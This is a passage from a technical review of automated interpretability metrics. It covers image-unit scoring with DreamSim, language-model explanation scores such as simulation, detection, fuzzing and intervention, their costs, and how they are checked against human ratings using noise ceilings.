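A unit's MIS is its average p over 20 tasks. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The number α controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5 as the difference grows. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only α to human data. They used a random 5% of the human-rated units (about 38 if drawn from all 767) to choose α so that the scores covered roughly the same range as people's. With one fitted number, there is little risk of overfitting to those ratings.

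Here is one task with invented average similarities:

| | To strongly activating references | To weakly activating references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating query | 0.60 | 0.25 | Δ⁺ = 0.35 |
| Weakly activating query | 0.28 | 0.33 | Δ⁻ = −0.05 |

So Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is 0.40. The published value of α is 0.16, but the formula can't produce the reported scores with that value. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ can't be more than 4, and the highest possible score would be σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65. The task in the table would get σ(0.16 × 0.40), or about 0.52. Zimmermann and colleagues report averages of 0.80 to 0.91 for whole networks, and 0.99 for the units with the highest scores.

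These results make sense if the difference is divided by 0.16. The task in the table then scores σ(0.40/0.16) = σ(2.5), or 0.92, and a score of 0.99 requires a difference of about 0.74. The paper's appendices do not mention division, and the same formula and value appear in the preprint that Zimmermann and colleagues posted in February 2024 and in the workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Division is therefore inferred from the reported scores, which multiplying cosine similarities by 0.16 could not have produced. An implementation of the formula should probably set α to 1/0.16, or 6.25.

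The mistake could change how units rank as well as the scale of their scores, because the sigmoid is applied before averaging. Suppose one unit has a difference of 0.3 in every task, while another has 0.7 in half its tasks and 0 in the rest. With division, the consistent unit scores 0.87 and the erratic one 0.74. With multiplication, the erratic unit scores slightly higher (0.514 compared with 0.512), because the sigmoid is almost a straight line over so small a range and the score therefore follows the average difference, which is higher for the erratic unit.

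Process of elimination can also raise a unit's MIS, just as it helps people in the same task. If the two queries are equally similar to the strongly activating references, those references don't help tell them apart. But if the weakly activating query is closer than the other query to the weakly activating references by 0.15, the score is σ(0.15/0.16), or 0.72. A unit can therefore score well above 0.5 because its weakly activating images look alike.

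### Choices that affect the score

Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the MIS depends on the explanation as well as the unit. They mostly used photographs as references, which had worked best for people. With synthetic images and the same settings, network averages were roughly 0.55 to 0.70, in line with people's lower scores for such images. Making synthetic images takes hundreds of passes through the network, while one pass over the dataset finds the top photographs for every unit. DreamSim's output for each photograph can be stored and reused, so scoring all the units in a network took less than an hour on average on one graphics processor.

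The choice of queries determines how hard the task is. By default, the queries are as extreme as in most of the human experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues also computed a version with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, where the strongly activating queries rank around 25,600 among the photographs instead of in the top 200. Testing whether an explanation covers ordinary activations requires this harder version.

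Scores based on different numbers of tasks are not strictly comparable, because the number of tasks affects which images are used. Cutting it from 20 to 10 would save little computation, but it would restrict the test to the top 100 images, with queries ranked between 91st and 100th.

The similarity model has a large effect on the scores of individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues compared DreamSim with two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS. All three ranked whole networks much as people did, but for single units the correlation with human scores was 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with DISTS and about 0.5 with LPIPS. An older measure may be good enough for comparing networks, but not for picking out units to study.

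DreamSim compares whole images, so a unit that responds to a small detail in otherwise different scenes may get a lower score than a person would give it. *Network Dissection* uses the location of the activation, but the MIS loses this information by averaging each channel over all positions before ranking the photographs.

It is less obvious how to combine the nine similarities. Klindt and colleagues took the highest, while the MIS takes the mean, and the choice affects how polysemantic units score. If a unit's references show five cats and four cars, and a query image of a cat has a similarity of 0.7 to each cat and 0.2 to each car, the highest value is 0.7 and the mean is 0.48. Taking the highest gives the unit full credit for having two clear meanings, while taking the mean lowers its score, which is preferable if the aim is to find units with a single meaning.

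### Using captions and a language model

The MIS doesn't describe what a unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that a model trained on both images and text might provide a description along with the score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* produces both by turning images into text and giving the text to a language model. It does this for SAE latents in image networks that divide a picture into patches, so each latent has an activation for each patch.

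The method divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 writes a caption for each cell. For each latent, the researchers select the ten images with the highest average activation. One of Google's Gemma language models receives the captions for five of these images, along with the latent's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. The researchers then give a language model (the same one, in their experiments) this explanation and the captions for the other five top images and five random images. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

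Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE type, image network and dataset. In one setup, shuffling the captions reduced the average from 0.35 to about zero, which shows that the captions carry useful information. When Gemma 4 was the language model, the versions with 4 billion and 26 billion parameters both scored 0.33.

A low score is hard to interpret because the problem may be in the captions, the explanation, the predictions or the latent itself. The researchers asked LLaVA to describe only textures, shapes and colours, and the most common words in the explanations were generic. If a latent responds to one species of bird and the captions mention only brown feathers, the latent will get a low score no matter how coherent it is.

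High scores also need careful interpretation, because half of the test images are random. Suppose a latent is fully active in half the cells of each top image and inactive everywhere else. A model that predicts 5 for every cell in the top images and 0 for every cell in the random images would reach a correlation of 0.58 with the truth without locating the latent's activity within any image. That is higher than any of the 27 averages. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that the latest vision-language models could write the explanation and make the predictions from the images themselves. This would remove captioning errors, but a model would still get credit for recognising random images.

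## Building an automated score for language-model features

Units in language models respond to text, so a second language model can read what activates them without the captions that image networks need. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) collected text that activated a neuron, had GPT-4 write an explanation of the neuron, and measured how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. Most later work follows this pattern.

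An invented latent illustrates how the scores behave. It activates on the word "court" when the word means a place to play sport. In a sample of 10 million tokens it activates 400 times, with a strength of 8 on the 300 uses in passages about tennis and 3 on the 100 in passages about basketball. It stays at zero on all 1,600 uses of "court" in the legal sense in the sample.

### Writing the explanation

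Paulo and colleagues also worked from a sample of 10 million tokens, which is still small for units that activate so rarely. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 15% never activated in the sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%, so a latent can look dead simply because the sample differs too much from that data.

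For each latent, Paulo and colleagues gave an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The choice of passages affects the explanation. The strongest passages for the invented latent are all about tennis, and an explainer given only those might write "the word 'court' in tennis reports". Passages from the whole range of activations would include some about basketball, and the explainer might then write "the word 'court'".

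The narrow explanation (tennis reports) predicts 75% of the latent's activations with no false positives. The broad explanation (the word "court") predicts all of them, but "court" appears 2,000 times in the sample and the latent activates on only 400 of those, so four out of five predictions are wrong. The narrow explanation is clearly better, but not every score ranks it higher.

Paulo and colleagues describe cases of both problems. One latent responds to "buffer" and to similar words such as "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation based on its strongest passages mentioned only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection, one of the tests described below, while an explanation based on the whole range scored 0.93. For a latent about food and leftovers, the explanation based on the strongest passages scored 0.89, while the one based on the whole range was a vague description of prepositions and articles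 and scored 0.54.

Ordinary language also adds some ambiguity. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron explanations. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A scorer has to choose an interpretation, and that choice affects the score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces prose explanations with a structured language, which should reduce this ambiguity.

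### Simulation

In simulation scoring, a language model reads the explanation and a passage and predicts the unit's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The simulator can make its predictions one token at a time, which takes many prompts. Alternatively, a single prompt can contain the whole passage with a placeholder after each token, and the software reads the probability that the simulator gives to each number at each placeholder. If the simulator gives 60% to 10, 30% to 8 and 10% to 0, the prediction is the weighted average, 8.4. Paulo and colleagues point out that companies selling access to the best closed models don't provide these probabilities for the text of a prompt.

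Most random passages don't activate a given neuron, so they provide little information about an explanation's coverage. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages that activate a neuron most with random ones. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and that testing the method mainly on the strongest activations partly avoids this problem.

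Top-and-random scoring can't be used to distinguish the two explanations of the invented latent, as with the "2000" neuron that Huang and colleagues imagined. Suppose the test uses five of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, all about tennis, and five random ones, each 32 tokens long. With either explanation, the simulator predicts activity on "court" in the tennis passages and nothing elsewhere, so both explanations score a correlation of 1. Even if two of the random passages mentioned a court of law, the broad explanation would still score 0.84. Over the full 10 million tokens, the broad explanation would score 0.43 and the narrow one 0.98.

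Very few neurons scored well even on this lenient test. In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. They tested 300 of these explanations and found a correlation of −0.1 between accuracy and simulation score. All 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, a researcher couldn't have used the simulation score to pick out the most accurate explanations in this group.

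### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the 0-to-10 predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and five passages, then says whether the latent activates anywhere in each one. These short answers take little compute, so researchers can test many more passages, including ones with weak activations. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random non-activating ones.

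With the broad explanation of the invented latent, the scorer correctly marks all 100 activating passages as activating. The 10 million tokens make 312,500 passages, so a random passage has about a 0.5% chance of mentioning a court of law. On average, the scorer wrongly marks only half a passage among the 100 non-activating ones, and its accuracy is about 99.7%. With the narrow explanation, it misses the 25 basketball passages and reaches 87.5%, so detection ranks the broad explanation higher even though it is worse.

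Harder negative examples would fix this. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, took them from passages that activated the ten latents whose directions were most similar to that of the latent being tested. Accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. But similar latents often activate on the same passages, and EleutherAI had not removed the overlaps, so some of the "non-activating" passages may have activated the tested latent. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the explanations were bad.

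Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens instead of whole passages. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the markings fit the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, all the passages activate the latent. Most have the activating tokens marked, and the rest have the same average number of other tokens marked at random. For the invented latent, the marking is correct in "She walked back onto the **court**" and wrong in "She **walked** back onto the court".

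Detection and fuzzing can disagree because an explanation may describe the right passages but not the right tokens, or the reverse. If the explanation of the invented latent were "passages about tennis", the scorer would do about as well at detection as with the narrow explanation. But it couldn't tell whether "court" or "walked" was the right token to mark, so its fuzzing score would be close to chance. If the explanation were "nouns that name places", the scorer would accept "court" and reject "walked", and do well at fuzzing. At detection, it would accept many passages from both groups, because many passages contain such a noun.

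Paulo and colleagues found a latent of the second kind, with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43. Its explanation, verbs that link a subject to additional information, correctly describes the marked tokens, such as "is" and "is needed", but such verbs also appear in many passages where the latent is inactive. Across 800 explanations, the correlation between fuzzing and detection scores was 0.73.

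Fuzzing scores correlated most closely with simulation scores, at 0.75, compared with 0.44 for detection. Simulation is still more demanding than fuzzing. Another latent responds to parts of web addresses that contain search parameters, and its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. To do well at fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise that the marked text was a web address, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the address were active.

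A low fuzzing score may also result from the scorer's limitations. In its 2024 tests, EleutherAI found that Llama 3 70B failed badly at recognising wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

### Surprisal and embedding

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask a model any questions. It uses a base model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much the explanation helps it predict a passage. The information value of an explanation *z* for a passage *x* is

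log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUROC when these values are used to separate activating passages from non-activating ones.

If the broad explanation raises the probability of "court" in a tennis passage from 0.1% to 3%, the passage gains ln 30, or about 3.4. A passage about a court of law could gain just as much. The other 31 tokens also affect the score. An explanation that mentions tennis makes "racket" and "serve" more likely too, so explanations that describe a topic tend to score better on surprisal than those that name a token.

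In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers. The score is the AUROC for picking out activating passages by their similarity to the explanation. For the invented latent, the explanation "the word 'court'" might have a similarity of 0.5 to legal passages, 0.4 to the activating sports passages and 0.1 to everything else. Every legal passage would then rank above the activating ones, but the AUROC would still be 0.995 because legal passages are so rare in the test.

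Embedding and surprisal scores correlate at 0.79 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.15 with simulation scores. Both depend mostly on the subject of a passage, so they are little help with grammatical patterns. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that activates on words such as "plus". Its explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" have no subject in common. They suggest using embedding scores for a quick first sort and checking explanations with both fuzzing and detection.

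### Telling different failures apart

A low score on any of these tests does not show what went wrong. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the possible causes with four scores: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Faithfulness, discussed below, concerns a unit's effect on the model's output.

To measure clarity, a language model writes new passages that fit the description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on random passages. If A is the share of pairs in which the written passage activates the unit more, the score is

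clarity = |2A − 1|

The absolute value gives credit to neurons that signal a concept with a negative activation. Ties have to count as half a win because latents are zero on nearly all text. The formula as printed gives ties no credit, so a description whose passages never activated the latent would get a perfect score of 1.

Suppose the model writes ten passages containing "court", and eight are about law. Only the other two activate the invented latent. The eight law passages tie with the random passages, so A is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, and the clarity of the broad explanation is 0.2. Ten passages that fit the narrow explanation would all activate the latent, giving a clarity of 1. Clarity therefore shows the fault in the broad explanation that detection misses.

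For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates real passages as 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly they express the description, and the researchers discard the 1s. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining passages. Purity is the average precision of those passages when ranked from strongest to weakest activation. Each passage that fits the description has a precision, which is the share of passages up to and including it that fit, and purity is the mean of these precisions.

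Purity helps detect a second meaning. If the invented latent responded just as strongly to recipes for lemon cake, its strongest passages might alternate between sport and cake. An explanation that mentioned only sport would then have a purity of (1 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 4/7 + 5/9)/5, or 0.68, for the first ten passages. The broad explanation of the original latent, however, would get an almost perfect purity score, because every strong activation is on the word "court". Puri and colleagues found this pattern in a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Its description, just "belt", had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity.

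The narrow explanation would get full marks on all three scores even though it leaves out basketball. Basketball passages activate the latent less than tennis passages do, so they never rank above a tennis passage. An explanation can therefore leave out a unit's weaker activations without lowering its scores.

Puri and colleagues also compared their scores with simulation scores, using published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, but lower purity. A high simulation score therefore did not indicate that a neuron had a single meaning.

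The choice of score can reverse a comparison between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues found a higher median detection score for a dictionary of 131,000 latents than for one of 16,000 (0.74 compared with 0.70), while Puri and colleagues found lower clarity for a dictionary of 65,000 latents than for one of 16,000 (0.46 compared with 0.57). These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and explainers differed. But latents in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific and so harder to describe exactly, which would reduce clarity without necessarily making it harder to reject random passages.

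### Predicting strength, and weighting the latents that matter most

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have been collecting scores without deciding what they want from a dictionary. They propose that its latents should be "atomic interpretable units", with one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent. They derive five criteria from this: no duplicates, no missing concepts, no latents with several meanings, no latents that never activate, and few active latents on any input.

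Their test for multiple meanings gives a language model three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a latent's activation range, and asks it to order them by activation. The score is the share of questions ordered correctly, and random guessing would get one in six right. For the invented latent, a question might include a recipe, a basketball report and a tennis report. With the broad explanation, the scorer could put the recipe last but would have to guess the order of the two sports reports, so it would be right half the time. With the narrow explanation, it would probably get the order right every time. Passages about courts of law would rarely appear, so the test still does little to detect false positives.

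Zhang and Wang object to yes-or-no scoring because a random sample of text may contain no activating passages for a rare latent, so an explanation can look perfect if the scorer always answers no. This problem comes from random sampling, and Paulo and colleagues avoid it by including 100 activating passages. The objection to the 0-to-10 scale is more convincing. The scale depends on a unit's highest activation, so a single extreme value can push the other scores toward zero. If the invented latent once reached 80, its tennis activations of 8 would become 1 on the scale and its basketball activations of 3 would round to 0.

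In a test with 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang swapped "high" and "middle" in the correct explanation. The ranking test gave the correct version a higher score for all 80 features, the 0-to-10 scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. These differences matter only if activation strength is meaningful, which Paulo and colleagues doubt for most latents.

Zhang and Wang also think latents should not count equally. They define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input. The ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, account for a median of 7.8% of that total. In tests of more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% on the ranking test and the rest averaged 64.1%. The difference is small and appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs, but it means an unweighted average slightly overstates how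 well people could understand the most dominant latents.

### Scoring without a written explanation

All these scores depend on the explainer as well as the latent. In the "buffer" case, the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with the same latent and test because the explainer saw different passages. Changing the prompt or the explainer can have similar effects. Paulo and Belrose therefore want to remove the explainer from the measurement when the question is whether the latent itself is interpretable.

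In intruder detection, a rater sees five passages and has to find the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, with their activating tokens marked. The intruder activates some other latent, and a similar number of its tokens are marked at random. The score is the rater's accuracy averaged over the ten parts of the range, and random guessing would score 20%.

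For the invented latent, four passages would have "court" marked and the fifth might have "butter" marked, so the score should be close to 100%. A latent that responded to "court" in every sense would score about as high. This is reasonable, since both latents are easy to understand, but it shows that the score does not depend on knowing exactly what a latent responds to.

Intruder detection can give a high score to a latent with two unrelated meanings. Suppose a latent responds equally often, and equally strongly, to sport courts and lemon cake. Four random activating passages will all be on one subject 2 times in 16 and split two and two 6 times in 16. In both cases the intruder is the only passage without a partner, and a careful rater will find it. In the other 8 cases the split is three and one, so two passages have no partner and the rater has a 50% chance of picking the intruder. Overall,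 the rater would be right 75% of the time, which falls in the second-highest of the five bands that Paulo and Belrose use to describe how interpretable a latent is.

A variation tests whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength. For the invented latent, a weak basketball passage would stand out among four strong tennis passages. With real latents, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when four passages came from the top tenth of the activation range and one from the bottom tenth. If most latents had a single meaning and were either on or off, accuracy should have stayed near the 20% expected by chance. With one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy was about 13%. Paulo and Belrose do not have a clear explanation for the difference.

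Intruder detection needs a capable language model; Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, barely above chance. Paulo and Belrose therefore also tried example embedding scoring, which needs less compute and adapts the two-image task to text. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the method uses these to compare query passages with activating and non-activating ones. Δ⁺ is calculated as in the MIS and Δ⁻ has the opposite sign, so each measures how much closer a query is to its own group than to the other. A tennis query might have a similarity of 0.45 to the activating passages and 0.10 to the others, so Δ⁺ is 0.35. A random query resembles neither group much, so Δ⁻ might be only 0.02. Paulo and Belrose calculate an AUROC from these differences over many queries.

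This works for the invented latent because sports passages resemble each other. It would fail for a latent that responds to "plus", since the small model compares whole passages and can't use the markings around the active tokens. When Paulo and Belrose used the method to separate passages from different parts of a latent's activation range, the AUROC was close to 0.5 except for the strongest tenth, where it was between 0.64 and 0.70.

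### Activation and effect

None of the scores so far measures what a unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. EleutherAI found a latent with a simple effect but no simple input pattern, like the latent for words about reputation. It activates on a jumble of function words and punctuation, and makes "she", "her" and "herself" more likely to come next.

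Bills and colleagues did have a score that involved the output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

If the changes are 0.002 and 0.010, the score is 0.8. The score still doesn't test whether an explanation describes a neuron's effect, because a simulator that predicted every activation perfectly would score 1 even if the explanation left that effect out. Atkinson and Feucht note that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, because it took less compute and gave similar results.

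Huang and colleagues used their transplant test to check whether explanations help to find the neurons that matter for a task. They chose tasks that depend on concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations (for example, naming a country's capital) and ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to each concept. On most tasks, transplanting the activations of the top-ranked neurons worked about as well as transplanting those of randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept worked far better, so the layers contained neurons with the right effect that were not found using the explanations. Even then, changing the model's behaviour took hundreds of neurons, which suggests that single neurons may be the wrong unit for this purpose.

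Intervention scoring, the fifth method from Paulo and colleagues, directly tests explanations of how a latent affects the model's output. They amplify the latent while the model writes a few words, and a second model estimates how likely the explanation is, given those words. The score is the average increase in the explanation's log-probability compared with text written without the intervention. Suppose amplifying the invented latent makes the model write about rackets and serves. If this raises the probability of the explanation "tennis" from 0.1% to 2%, the score is ln 20, or about 3.0. The probability of the explanation "the word 'court'" might rise only from 0.1% to 0.15%, for a score of about 0.4.

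A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe but not informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a low fuzzing score is not a good reason to discard a latent.

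Faithfulness, the fourth score from Puri and colleagues, measures how much more often the described concept appears in the model's output when the unit is amplified. If the concept appears in 2% of outputs with the unit switched off and in 30% at the best level of amplification, faithfulness is (0.30 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or 0.29. Average scores were about 0.01 for neurons in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 for SAE latents. A unit that suppresses a concept can't score well, even if its description is accurate. Puri and colleagues also didn't check whether the amplified text still made sense.

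Explanations based on inputs often fail to describe a unit's effects, so Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used two methods to give the explainer information about outputs. VocabProj multiplies a unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal activity into a score for each token, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange amplifies the unit on a few random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching through millions of tokens for text that activates the unit.

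Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions on both inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass. If only one of five sentences containing "court" were about tennis, the invented latent's average would be 1.6 against 0, and the broad explanation would pass. In the output test, a judge sees one set of text written with the unit amplified and two sets written with other units amplified, and has to choose the set that matches the description. A judge that guessed would be right 33% of the time.

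Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The output-based descriptions generally did better on the output test, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues call that test fairly noisy. Descriptions that combined the two kinds of information usually did best on both tests. For example, one unit activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to see that its role is probably to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

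Output-based descriptions can also help with latents that appear dead, which no test based on known activating passages can score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used VocabProj and TokenChange to guess what might activate 1,850 such latents, and managed to activate 576 of them.

Latents that activate on different inputs can also have the same effect. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in a small model, one that activates on "the" and another on words such as "their" and "whose". They rarely activate together, but amplifying either one makes the token "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Input-based explanations of the two latents would be accurate but would not show that their effects overlap.

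### What automated scoring costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. This is roughly 0.1 to 0.6 cents per latent, down from 13 cents.

The low figures seem to include very little testing. EleutherAI's price list gives $3,400 per million latents for explanations from Claude and $2,540 for detection or fuzzing with a single prompt of five passages. For 1.5 million latents that comes to about $8,900, close to the published total. Paulo and colleagues later estimated the cost of scoring with 100 passages per latent, not including the explanations:

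| Method | Input tokens per latent | Llama 70B, per 100,000 latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these prices, detection for 1.5 million latents would cost about $8,800 with Llama and $82,500 with Claude. Embedding scoring is cheaper, at about $50 per 100,000 latents.

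In the table, detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation and about a thirtieth as much as the token-by-token form, given the same model and number of passages. Using Llama instead of Claude cuts the cost by about another 90%. Paulo and colleagues consider Llama a fair substitute for Claude in detection and fuzzing, where the two models gave similar scores, but Claude was better at simulation.

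The dollar amounts date from 2024 and 2025, and model prices change quickly, so the token counts are a better basis for planning. For example, at $1 per million input tokens, a detection test with 100 passages would cost 1.7 cents per latent, plus a little for the 240 tokens of output. Human ratings still cost much more. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgeted about $2.20 to check one explanation of one neuron, with three raters for each of 180 inputs. That is 40 times the cost of the 100-passage detection test with Claude and about 370 times the cost of the same test with Llama.

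## Checking an automated score against human judgement

The scores in the last two sections all stand in for human judgement, so researchers have to check them against it. They can first measure how well a score correlates with existing human ratings, then compare that correlation with the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any metric could reach given the noise in those ratings. The hardest test is to predict how people will rate new units before asking them. Zimmermann and colleagues did all three for the MIS, while checks of language-model scores have mostly measured only the correlation.

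### Correlation with existing ratings

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores in the IMI dataset. When they averaged scores within each of 14 experimental conditions, the Pearson correlation was 0.98 and the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.94. For individual units, both correlations were 0.80.

The 0.98 correlation is the weaker evidence of the two. The 14 conditions come from only nine networks, because two of the networks appear in several settings, presumably the harder versions of the task from the 2023 study. On the standard task with photographs, all nine networks averaged about 80%, so the correlation is probably high largely because harder queries lower both scores. Averaging over many units also hides a metric's mistakes, which makes it hard to distinguish a good metric from a mediocre one. LPIPS and DISTS match human judgements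 less well than DreamSim on single units, but their correlations across conditions were still 0.98 and 0.99.

### The noise ceiling

A unit's human score is the share of about 30 people who answered correctly. Its true score, T, would be the share among an unlimited number of people. Suppose that true scores average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between units. The measured score, H, varies more than T because 30 right-or-wrong answers add noise:

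Var(H) = Var(T) + E[T(1 − T)]/30

The last term is the usual variance of a proportion, averaged over units. E[T(1 − T)] is 0.80 − (0.80² + 0.10²), or 0.15, so the noise adds 0.005 to a true variance of 0.010. A perfect metric would give every unit its true score, and its correlation with the measured scores would be

√(Var(T)/Var(H)) = √(0.010/0.015) ≈ 0.82

This matches the ceiling that Zimmermann and colleagues report. The fraction under the root is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between units. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on scoring the meanings of words, uses the same formula and divides each correlation by the ceiling. For the MIS, that gives 0.80/0.82, so its correlation with the true scores would be about 0.98.

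That conclusion depends heavily on the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), on the same problem in brain recordings, warns that ceilings are harder to estimate than they look. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the ceiling would be 0.91, and the MIS would correlate at only 0.88 with the true scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues say they estimated their ceiling from 1,000 simulations, each of which treated a unit's measured score as its true score and drew random answers with that chance of being correct. Measured scores contain noise, which makes them more spread out than true scores, so this procedure makes the ceiling too high. In the example above, it would give 0.87 instead of 0.82. If the published 0.82 is too high for this reason, the real ceiling is about 0.70, and the MIS should not have reached 0.80. The actual calculation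 therefore probably differed a little from the description. The safest conclusion is only that the ceiling is about 0.80 or higher, because the MIS reached that value.

With 767 units, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.77 to 0.82. If the ceiling is 0.82, we can't use these ratings to distinguish the MIS from a perfect metric or to show that a new version is better. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that testing future versions may take more human ratings. Under the assumptions above, 120 answers per unit would raise the ceiling to 0.94. At the earlier estimate of $3.60 for every 30 answers, collecting 90 more answers for each of the 767 units would cost about $8,300.

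Collecting more human answers would not remove errors that people and the metric share. For example, ruling out the wrong option can raise both a unit's human score and its MIS. A unit scored this way strengthens the correlation even if nobody knows what it responds to.

### Predicting ratings in advance

Zimmermann and colleagues already had the IMI ratings when they designed the MIS, and they fitted one number in the score to a small part of those ratings, so they also tested it on units that people had not yet rated. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 unrated units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high groups averaged 0.99 in both networks. The low groups averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50.

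They then paid 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a total of about $660 to do the two-image task for these units. People did best on the high groups and worst on the low groups, with the randomly chosen units from the 2023 study in between. The differences were statistically significant, and the human scores were close to the predicted ones. This is good evidence that the MIS can find the most and least interpretable units in a network.

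The correlation across the new units was 0.85, but this does not mean the MIS did better than before. Choosing units from the two extremes spreads out the true scores, which raises the ceiling as well as the correlation. If half the units had a true score of 0.99 and half had 0.61, with 30 answers each, the ceiling would be about 0.95. The gap between 0.85 and 0.95 suggests that, within the groups, people found real differences that the MIS did not capture. The experiment also included no new units from the middle of the range, where most units are.

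### Language-model scores

For its 2023 study, OpenAI had contractors write and evaluate explanations of neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This is evidence against the worry that GPT-4 might write explanations that help a language model predict activations but make no sense to people. GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating activations and, as OpenAI acknowledged, at writing explanations.

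These preferences support using the score to choose between explanations, but they don't show that people find a neuron with a score of 0.6 easier to understand than one with a score of 0.4. Huang and colleagues also found many errors in explanations with high scores, which is another reason for caution.

Paulo and Belrose made a more direct comparison by giving people and language models the same intruder task. They did the human ratings themselves for 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, judging 10 to 20 sets of five passages for most latents. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and their accuracy on each latent had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They usually did better than Claude, so Claude's success probably did not depend on patterns that people can't see. But they knew the method and what latents tend to look like, so other people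 might find fewer intruders.

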